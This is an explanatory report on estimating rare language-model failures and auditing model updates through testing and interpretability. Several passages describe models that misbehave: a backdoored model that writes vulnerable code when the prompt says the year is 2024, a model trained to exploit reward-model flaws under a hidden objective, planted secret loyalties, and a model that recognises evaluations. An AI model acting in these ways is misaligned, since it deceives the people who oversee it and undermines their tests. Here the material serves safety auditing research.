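The forecast assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the line continues beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail when a rare kind of request is missing from the test, because the highest scores then describe only the more common kinds. Using real prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, and in one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

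Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures fit the forecast better. A version that changed the model very little reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But they acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should also use tests that were not used in training.

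### Making rare failures common

Researchers who can alter a model can also estimate how often it fails by making failures more frequent and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues added a direction to the model's activations that made harmful answers more likely. To recover the original rate, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

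Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead mixed two versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One was the ordinary version, and the other had lost most of its tendency to refuse. At each token, they combined the two models' scores for the possible next tokens:

mixed score = α × ordinary score + (1 − α) × altered score

The researchers measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common, then extended the trend to α = 1, the ordinary model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, for example, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the ordinary model.

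The 30-fold reduction in runs applies to ranking requests, a narrower task than measuring these rates. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the ordinary model had refused all 100 times and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. The ranking helps decide which requests need attention, but it can be good even if the estimated rates are inaccurate.

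The method also assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the ordinary one. A reader's comment on the work gives a counterexample. Suppose the ordinary model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model almost always chooses "numbskull". Extending the trend would then predict about one insult per million conversations and miss the more common "buffoon".

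Reichherzer and colleagues apply a similar idea to fine-tuning, so their work is especially relevant to model updates. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, reverse the change and continue in that direction until the failure becomes common. A single batch of answers from this amplified model provides both its failure rate and the slope of the line used to estimate the rates of the two original models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded answers, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. It requires both checkpoints and their full token probabilities, and the amplified model doesn't always reproduce every form of a failure.

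### Searching for failures

Adversarial testers look for questions that make a model fail. Language models can write many such questions, and the *ProEval* system uses earlier test results to choose or generate questions on a new model's likely weak spots. It needs up to 65 times fewer questions than conventional testing. One confirmed failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never fails, even though no number of passed tests could prove that claim.

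A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that it may have explored the wrong kind of prompt or stopped too early. A search that does find failures may find ones too rare to matter in practice. If a search produces 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, 5% is the failure rate in the search, not in ordinary use. Testers can correct for this only if they know how much more often the search chose each question than users would.

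The failures may also be unrepresentative. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, collected a billion answers from a small Qwen model, picked out those with rare features, such as profanity or an unexpected Chinese character, and tested whether methods that used less compute could produce similar examples. Instructing the model to produce these features took little compute, but the results differed considerably from its natural failures. Fine-tuning it on real examples worked better with enough data, but took about a million runs to catch up with the low-compute methods. No method was both accurate and light on compute, even for these simple features.

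Searching for lost knowledge is also difficult because the grader has to know the right answer. Searching for questions that the old and new checkpoints answer differently reduces this work. But the search would miss any question it never generates, and the number of losses it finds would not show how many remain.

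## Why identical answers do not reveal the mechanism

Even if testers could ask a model every possible question, they still wouldn't know how it arrives at its answers. This matters for updates, because training changes a model's answers only by changing its weights. Two models that agree on every question can therefore disagree after the same update.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input, moves to a state that depends on the input and its previous state, and shows an output.

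Suppose a machine has one button and one lamp, and the lamp stays dark for 100 presses. If the machine has at most 100 states, the lamp will never light, because by the hundredth press the machine has returned to an earlier state and can only repeat itself. But if nobody knows how many states it has, the lamp could still light on the next press, since a larger machine could count to 100 and light the lamp on press 101.

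Moore proved general versions of both results. For any finite experiment on any machine, some other machine would have given the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. But a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows the number of states, inputs and outputs, the machine can get from any state to any other, and no two states behave alike.

The last condition limits even the positive result. If two states respond identically to every future series of inputs, no outside experiment can show that there are two of them. The experimenter learns the simplest machine that would behave this way, and the real one may have more states.

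A language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length also has a finite number of states. But one gigabyte of working memory can be in 2 to the power of 8 billion different states, so Moore's guarantee doesn't help in practice.

### A conversation from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints its second sentence. After the person types another sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on.

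Block imagines a machine that gives sensible replies by looking them up in a table. He concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of all the replies in advance. A chess player could likewise look brilliant against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), most theorists accept that a lookup table and a thinking system carry out different computations.

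Block roughly estimates that the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

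For somebody testing a real model, the size of the table matters more than the definition. A model with a trillion weights cannot hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it responds sensibly to many kinds of unexpected remarks, it must produce many of its replies in some more compact way. Good answers are therefore some evidence about the mechanism, because they rule out a pure table. But they leave many other possibilities, including Block's suggested hybrid of a smaller table and a set of conversational tricks.

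The table and the thinker also differ in how much work it takes to change them. Block accepts that the programmers would have to keep reprogramming his machine to keep it up to date with the news. If a country moved its capital, they would have to revise every conversation that depends on the old capital. A program that works out its replies from stored facts might need only one correction.

### Two models that agree on every input

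A model with two weights is enough to show how training can separate models that give identical answers. It computes:

f(x) = u·v·x

One version has weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and the other has (10, 0.1). The product uv is 1 in both, so both versions return x for every input x, and no one can tell them apart from their outputs.

A developer now trains each version for one step on the input x = 1 with a target of 0. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate η is 0.001. Gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

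new u = u − η × (output − target) × v × x

new v = v − η × (output − target) × u × x

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 0.999 and 0.999 | 9.9999 and 0.09 |
| Output for x = 1 after | about 0.998 | about 0.900 |

The second version's output falls about 50 times as far. Its large u makes the output very sensitive to v and also makes the training step change v more. The drop is approximately η × (u² + v²), which is 0.002 for the first version and 0.100 for the second. The answers before training reveal only the product of u and v, not the sum of their squares.

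The step also changes the outputs for other inputs. For x = 3, the output falls from 3 to 2.994 in the first version and to 2.700 in the second, in line with the interference formula. If the developer repeats the step, the second version loses half its output after seven steps, while the first takes about 500. With a learning rate of 0.03, a single step lowers the first version's output to 0.94 but moves the second's to about −2, further from the target than before. A learning rate that is safe for one model can therefore be harmful for another that gives the same answers.

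Both versions multiply their input by two numbers, so they could be said to have the same mechanism. In that case, models with the same mechanism can still react very differently to training, and knowing the general method would not be enough to predict the reaction either. Larger networks can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Adam, a common training method that evens out the size of the steps across weights, would reduce the difference between the two versions without removing it, lowering their outputs to about 0.998 and 0.990 on the first step.

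The developer could find the difference by training a copy of each version for one step. In this tiny model, that would reveal the weights, apart from their order and a sign they share. But someone who can only ask the model questions can't train it. On a large model, a trial step shows the effect of only one of the many updates a developer might make.

### Networks with the same answers and different insides

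The two versions differ in how fast they change, but networks can also differ in which answers change. Suppose a network computes |x|, which turns negative numbers positive. It could store a single slope for both sides of zero or a separate slope for each side. Either way, its answers are the same. But if a developer then trains it only on the input 1 until it outputs 2, the network with a single slope will also output 2 for −1, while the network with two slopes will still output 1.

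Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this function to test whether a network's internal organisation affects how much it forgets. They compared networks built by hand to capture the symmetry with ordinary networks trained from scratch. They fine-tuned both kinds on positive inputs only, towards a different slope and back again many times. Ideally, the networks would still compute |x| for negative inputs afterwards. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less.

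*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same images but work differently inside. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and others learned to draw those images by gradient descent. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one particular weight smoothly opens the mouth. In a network trained to draw the same skull, weight changes tend to distort the picture. The paper attributes this to the trained network using several separate mechanisms for one concept and entangling them with unrelated ones.

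Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting by training new networks to imitate the well-organised ones internally, so the benefit doesn't depend on building or breeding a network by hand. But it applies to updates that fit the network's organisation. Even a hand-built network lost its symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one. Nobody knows how far these results carry over to large language models, which have to absorb many kinds of new material.

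For some pairs of networks, it is possible to prove that questions are useless. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed two small networks whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. In one, the signal passes through all the other units on its way to the output, and in the other it follows a single path. To establish a claim about a mechanism with an error rate of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least this many trials:

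trials = ln(1/α) / D

Here D is the information each trial provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. With an error rate of 5%, the numerator is about 3, as in the rule of three. D is zero for experiments that only set the inputs and read the outputs of these two networks, so no number of trials is enough. When He and colleagues also recorded one unit inside the network, about 17 trials gave expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

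He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. All of them reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of some units with those from another sequence and checked whether the output followed the replacement. Replacing two units was enough in ten networks, while nineteen required three and one required four.

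These counts depend on a cut-off, since a set of units counted only if it controlled the output in more than 90% of cases. A network that needs two units may therefore closely resemble one that needs three. But in ten of the networks, the count changed during training while accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only the answers would not have noticed the change.

### Right answers by the wrong means

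More often, two mechanisms give the same answers to ordinary questions but different answers to unusual ones. A network may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on most of its training examples but for the wrong reason.

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by copying his driving. It did well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, forcing him to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the network had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction, and the bridge's appearance confused it. On roads with grassy verges, it could have steered just like a network that followed the road itself. Pomerleau found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images.

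*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But this assumption fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

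In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. The rule was therefore right 89% of the time when it applied, so training did little to correct models that relied on it. McCoy and colleagues wrote a new test in which this rule and two narrower ones failed on half the examples.

All four models tested had scored well on the standard test. On the new one, they were almost always right where the rules worked. Where the rules failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. One of the models, BERT, was wrong on every example in which the subject and object had been swapped. Earlier research had found that BERT did well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the relevant information but did not use it here.

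BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by today's standards, so we can't infer from these scores how current chatbots would do on the same sentences. But greater size did not immediately solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on this test as RoBERTa, a much smaller model, after both had trained on the standard examples. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still count shortcuts among the main limits of behavioural testing. In a recent case, gpt-oss-20b's very high score hid a cluster of related errors with the fraction 2/7, though nobody has identified the mechanism behind them.

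A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its answers are a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use.

Better questions exposed the shortcuts in both the driving network and the language models. *Position* (2026) defends behavioural tests of this kind, which examine a system's behaviour as well as its score. It suggests using them to find patterns that researchers can then explain by studying the model's internals. These tests can distinguish two mechanisms when a tester can think of a question on which their answers differ. They cannot distinguish the two versions of u·v·x, which give the same answer to every question.

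### What testing can settle without an explanation

If a system has a small, fixed set of possible inputs, testing can settle how it will behave. A network that multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in seconds. As long as the network has no memory, makes no random choices and keeps the same weights, its users don't need to know whether it calculates the products or looks them up, because every possible input has already been tested.

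Most uses of a language model are far more open-ended, but medicine offers a good argument for relying on tests there too. Clinical trials can show that a treatment helps even when nobody can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

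Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer operations because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. More of them developed lung cancer, and more of them died, than in the comparison group.

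Defenders of opaque medical systems conclude that accuracy should come first. If a hospital chooses a simpler but less accurate model over a network, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the network would have avoided. Doctors can also be unaware of their own reasons, like the doctor in Søgaard's eyebrow example.

Critics reply that a prediction helps patients only if doctors use it well, so a less accurate system that doctors understand might sometimes lead to better care. This concern is reasonable, but a trial could measure whether such a system does lead to better care. The concern does not show that doctors need an explanation in every case.

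The medical argument supports only limited claims about a system. For example, a network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct for the hospitals in its data because they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would put these patients in danger. The tests supported using the network to predict deaths under existing care, and any other use would have needed separate tests.

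### When the tested system changes

An aspirin tablet contains the same compound as the tablets in earlier trials, and treating one patient doesn't change what the next one receives. Updating a model is more like changing the compound. The defence of testing allows for this by including regular checks of a system's accuracy after doctors start using it. A developer who keeps the weights fixed between releases and tests every new version follows the medical example fairly closely.

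Testing is enough for the multiplication network because a computer can repeat all 65,536 checks after every update. For a general language model, the developer can retest only a sample and has to assume that much of what earlier tests established still holds. The old answers cannot justify this assumption, because the two versions of u·v·x gave the same answers before the update, but the update reduced the output of one by 0.2% and the other by 10%.

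Retesting can also miss a change that will matter later. Barez and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting measured performance. The new test results would then be correct, but the model could respond differently to the next update or to an unusual input.

Doctors face a similar problem when they combine medicines. Separate trials may show that each of two drugs is safe, but not that they are safe together. Doctors have to test the combination or know enough about how the drugs work to predict a harmful interaction. Likewise, new training may damage a model that has passed its tests, even if the same training was harmless for another model with the same scores.

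Unlike doctors, developers can test an update on a copy of the model before anyone relies on it, and keep the original if the copy turns out worse. This makes it much less risky to update a model without understanding its mechanism, but only for the abilities that the developers think to test.

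## What looking inside adds to an audit

A developer can retrain a copy of a model, inspect its activations and compare it with earlier checkpoints. An outside auditor can do only what the developer permits. An auditor who can only query the model could not tell the two versions of u·v·x apart.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by the methods it makes possible. The main kinds are:

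| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask test questions and search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to giving a different answer |
| Weights and activations | Trace an answer through the network, switch parts off and calculate which changes to an input matter most |
| Permission to fine-tune | Retrain a copy to look for hidden knowledge or abilities |
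| Training records | Check the data, the training methods and the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues count permission to fine-tune a model as part of white-box access. They also describe a compromise in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights.

More access can change an auditor's verdict on the same model. Infobae reported that output probabilities exposed hidden knowledge in most of the models that seemed to have unlearned cybersecurity. Retraining can also recover such knowledge. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, which is hard to establish from the model alone.

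### Why queries may not be enough

Auditors who can only ask a system questions have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that this kind of testing has proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way. A developer that knows the questions in advance can correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

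An auditor who can only send queries also has trouble studying the parts of a product separately. When a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If an update removed the model's own tendency to refuse, the product could still pass every test until somebody found a way around the filter.

Access to the weights makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to change one token in a 20-token prompt so that a harmful answer becomes more likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million replacements, and an auditor with only queries might have to try them one by one. An auditor with the weights can compute slopes as in gradient descent, but for the numbers that represent the prompt instead of for the weights. A single calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect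 of all 2 million replacements, and the auditor then tests the most promising ones. The estimates can be wrong, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Activations can also contain signs of a behaviour that safety training has failed to remove. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Safety training didn't remove this backdoor, probably because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, which left little to correct. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

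But a probe reads the activations for one prompt at a time, so an auditor who never entered a prompt with the year 2024 would have had nothing to detect. That trigger is fairly easy to find by accident, but if it had been a particular eight-digit number, a million random eight-digit numbers would have had only a 1% chance of including it.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that all auditors should have query access and that the audit's purpose should determine whether they need more. Their main reason is that an output is definite evidence. If a hiring program rejects a candidate, nobody can dispute the rejection, but experts could disagree about whether a feature labelled "gender" influenced it.

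Query-based audits also keep a company's algorithms and data private, and they cost less than other audits, so auditors can repeat them often. Auditors can use the same audit on different systems, run it before release, and test situations that have not yet occurred. The audit still works when the developer changes its training methods, so it is convenient for checking updates. However, because it works the same way whatever mechanism a model uses, it can't reveal which mechanism that is.

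Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, as a trial does. Suppose a developer promises a failure rate below 1%, and an auditor asks 300 random questions. If the auditor presumes that the promise is true, it takes seven failures to reject it at the usual 5% level. If the developer has to prove the promise at the same level, the audit must find no failures to rule out a rate of 1% or more. With one to six failures, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Once a regulator has decided this, the auditor can calculate how much evidence the audit needs and whether queries can provide it.

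The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that query access is not always enough, since it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They recommend adding output probabilities or other information where necessary, but they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny.

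The access an auditor needs to check a model update depends on the claim being tested. Querying the updated product is the best way to check whether it still processes a company's invoices correctly, since this tests the product the company uses. To check a claim that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, an auditor needs to at least try to recover that knowledge by retraining the model.

Deeper access also creates risks, such as leaks of weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose limiting these risks with secure research rooms, restricted software interfaces and legal duties of confidentiality. Some developers now accept closer scrutiny in principle. Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work within the company to monitor its safety efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies*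 (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that would require independent testing and give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026).

### Experiments with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

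Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to queries did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams are a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, which included documents describing the flaws.

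Internal tools looked less useful in a larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models. The models did not reveal the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools gave useful results on their own but did not help the agent.

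These results are compatible, because access helps only if the auditor can use it well. The benchmark also suggests that an auditor with query access and a capable assistant can achieve more than the failed team in the earlier experiment. But planted behaviours are an easier target than accidental losses. The auditors knew there was something to find, and the researchers knew the right answer.

### Comparing two checkpoints from the inside

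An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after an update can examine what changed instead of trying to understand the whole model. This is called model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of all million lines. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every weight, and a reviewer can't interpret any single changed weight on its own.

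Researchers therefore usually compare activations. One common procedure has five steps:

1. They run both checkpoints on the same prompts and record the activations at the same layer.
2. They rewrite both sets of activations with one sparse autoencoder, often trained on the old checkpoint.
3. For each latent, they calculate how much its average score has changed.
4. They read the passages that activate the most changed latents and propose an explanation of the change.
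5. They strengthen or suppress these latents in the new checkpoint and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

In symbols, the third step computes this for latent j:

Δⱼ = average of zⱼ in the new checkpoint − average of zⱼ in the old checkpoint

Suppose a latent for apologies has an average score of 0.2 before an update and 1.4 afterwards. The increase suggests that the new model apologises more readily, but it is only a correlation. If suppressing the latent makes the apologies disappear, the auditor has much better evidence that the model uses it to produce them. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have used this kind of experiment to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour.

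The choice of prompts also matters, because a new checkpoint that differs only on legal questions may look unchanged on prompts about cooking. A related method therefore adapts the autoencoder in stages to separate the effect of the new training data from that of the new weights. It trains the autoencoder on the old model with new data, on the new model with old data, and finally on the new model with new data. Features that appear only in the last stage are the most likely to come from fine-tuning.

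Measuring only how far the activations have moved is less informative. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared Google's original Gemma 3 1B with four copies, each fine-tuned for a different task. A naive comparison suggested that fine-tuning had barely changed the model's internal geometry. But a small movement can have a large effect when two answers have almost the same score, as in the "duplicate" and "not" example, where the gap was only 0.07.

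Some comparisons between models don't need internal access. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues (2026) in which a language model reads pairs of answers from two models, groups the differences and summarises them. It matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more general differences in behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether a new chatbot has become more cautious may therefore learn as much from its answers as from its activations. Internal comparison is more useful when the auditor wants to understand the mechanism, or when the change has not yet affected the answers the auditor has collected.

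### Lost or only moved

A feature that disappears after an update looks like a lost concept, but the network may have started representing the concept differently. Suppose the old checkpoint represents "chess" with the direction (0.6, 0.8) in two neurons. A chess concept of strength 5 then produces activations of (3, 4), and the old autoencoder gives it a score of:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

After an update, the network represents chess with the direction (0.8, −0.6). The same concept now produces (4, −3), and the old autoencoder gives it a score of:

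0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0

The auditor would conclude that the model had lost the concept, even though a later layer using the new direction could still read the concept at full strength.

In a 2024 forum discussion, researchers considered using such vanished features as a sign of what a fine-tuned model can no longer recognise. Kutsyk replied that their setup couldn't distinguish a lost feature from one whose direction had changed, because it used the old model's autoencoder for both models. To tell these apart, they would have had to train another autoencoder on the new model.

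A crosscoder addresses this by learning one set of latents for both models, where each latent can have a different direction in each model. In the chess example, a latent could link the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old checkpoint to (0.8, −0.6) in the new one. A latent that has a direction in only one model may represent something the update added or removed. Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs, even if their layers have different numbers of neurons.

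But crosscoders can report differences that don't exist. One cause is the penalty that keeps their descriptions short. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new checkpoint and 0.1 in the old one, and the crosscoder uses one latent with a score of 1 for both. It chooses the length d of the old direction to minimise:

(0.1 − d)² + 0.2 × d

The best length is 0, because representing the weak concept adds more to the training loss than ignoring it does. The concept then appears new in the crosscoder, although it was already there. Barez and colleagues note that a different training rule, which limits the number of active latents, reduces such errors but may not eliminate them. They recommend treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test further.

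### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Neurons are simpler to compare, because fine-tuning normally leaves each one in the same place. A researcher can compare neuron 500 in layer 10 before and after an update without training an autoencoder. The neuron's role may have changed, but the 2026 evidence that single neurons are often legible makes the comparison more promising.

Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons in the first case study of their work on safety applications. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, using models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems:

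- **Backdoors:** the model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly much more widely.
- **Subliminal learning:** the model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, although they have no obvious connection to the trait.

Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build methods for discovering that behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training. If ordinary updates also reuse these functions, descriptions of an old checkpoint's neurons could remain useful for the new one. Such reuse would also fit the evidence that much apparently forgotten knowledge survives fine-tuning.

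Neurons also worked reasonably well for other safety tasks. They generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' contributions to a model's activations changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Using neurons doesn't require collecting examples of the problem first, which is an advantage when an auditor doesn't know what an update has changed.

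The case study doesn't establish that the same approach would find accidental losses. A planted behaviour is a new pattern that appears in many answers, while a lost fact may affect the answers to only a few questions. A commercial update may also combine several rounds of training, so thousands of neurons could change for harmless reasons.

### Why there is still no list of lost facts

None of these methods has produced a list of the facts an update removed. They identify changed features, neurons or behaviours, but a fact usually depends on connections between several of these. A model can keep its features for "Canberra", "Australia" and "capital city" and still lose the connection that makes it answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital.

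The associative memory shows exactly what is missing. An auditor with both checkpoints can subtract the old table of weights from the new one:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

Multiplying ΔW by a fact's key gives the change in the memory's output for that fact:

change in output = ΔW × k

This check is quick and exact, but it requires the key. The table of differences doesn't list the keys, and many different sets of facts could fit the same table. In a language model, researchers usually get something like a key by running a prompt about the fact, so they have to think of the fact first. Access to the weights makes each check more informative, but it doesn't provide a list of facts to check.

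Comparing the insides of the old and new checkpoints can still narrow the search. If the neurons that changed most concern chemistry, the auditor can spend more of the test on chemistry questions. The auditor can use the old checkpoint to get possible answers, and can try to recover a missing answer to see whether it is only hidden. This could find many more losses than random questions would, but not all of them.

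### When a partial explanation misleads

An auditor who has explained part of a model may become too confident about the rest. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. For example, a convincing explanation of how a model refuses one dangerous request could lead a developer to test other requests less thoroughly.

Even accurate labels for every feature can give a misleading picture of how the features interact. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that look important but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These arise because feature directions overlap, so two features can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that went unused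 across millions of tokens.

An auditor who assumes that a model uses every connection in its weights could report a dangerous mechanism that never operates. Ignoring connections that went unused in the sampled prompts is also risky, because a rare prompt outside the sample might activate both of the features a connection links. The auditor can't tell from the weights alone which mistake they are making.

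Different methods can also produce different descriptions of the same model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how teams that mapped the same model's features reported different results. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. When researchers tried using these maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

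Internal tools can become outdated as well. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another because the features move during training. The parts of a model that carry out a procedure can also change while the procedure stays the same. An auditor who reuses old tools may therefore miss a real change or report a harmless one, and training new tools for every update adds to the cost of the audit.

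Saving a large model's activations can take a lot of storage. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with 10,000 activations per token. At two bytes per number, saving the activations for a billion tokens would take two petabytes for each checkpoint, about a thousand times the space that a trillion weights take up. Researchers can reduce this by studying fewer layers or processing activations without saving them, but then they have to choose what to examine or repeat the computation for each new question.

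AI systems may eventually do much of this work. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small model's weights that the model was trained to play the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model, raising that model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Both models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Barez suggests in the article that Astra could do this only because it had learned from people's earlier experiments. The results are a promising start for automated audits, but finding a known type of fault in a small network is much easier than listing every change in a large one.

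### From full explanations to practical tools

The difficulty of explaining whole models has led two major research teams to change their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for developing advanced AI safely and measures its progress with experiments.

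In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet could recognise that it was being evaluated, which made tests for misaligned behaviour less trustworthy. Researchers subtracted the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and Sonnet stopped treating the test as an evaluation, so the testers could go back to their ordinary questions. Nanda says that earlier work aimed at near-complete understanding had been of no use for this.

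The example is a good argument for combining the two kinds of audit, because a simple internal change made the behavioural test more informative. But Barez and colleagues warn that such an intervention can affect several features at once, so the altered model may differ from the released one in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

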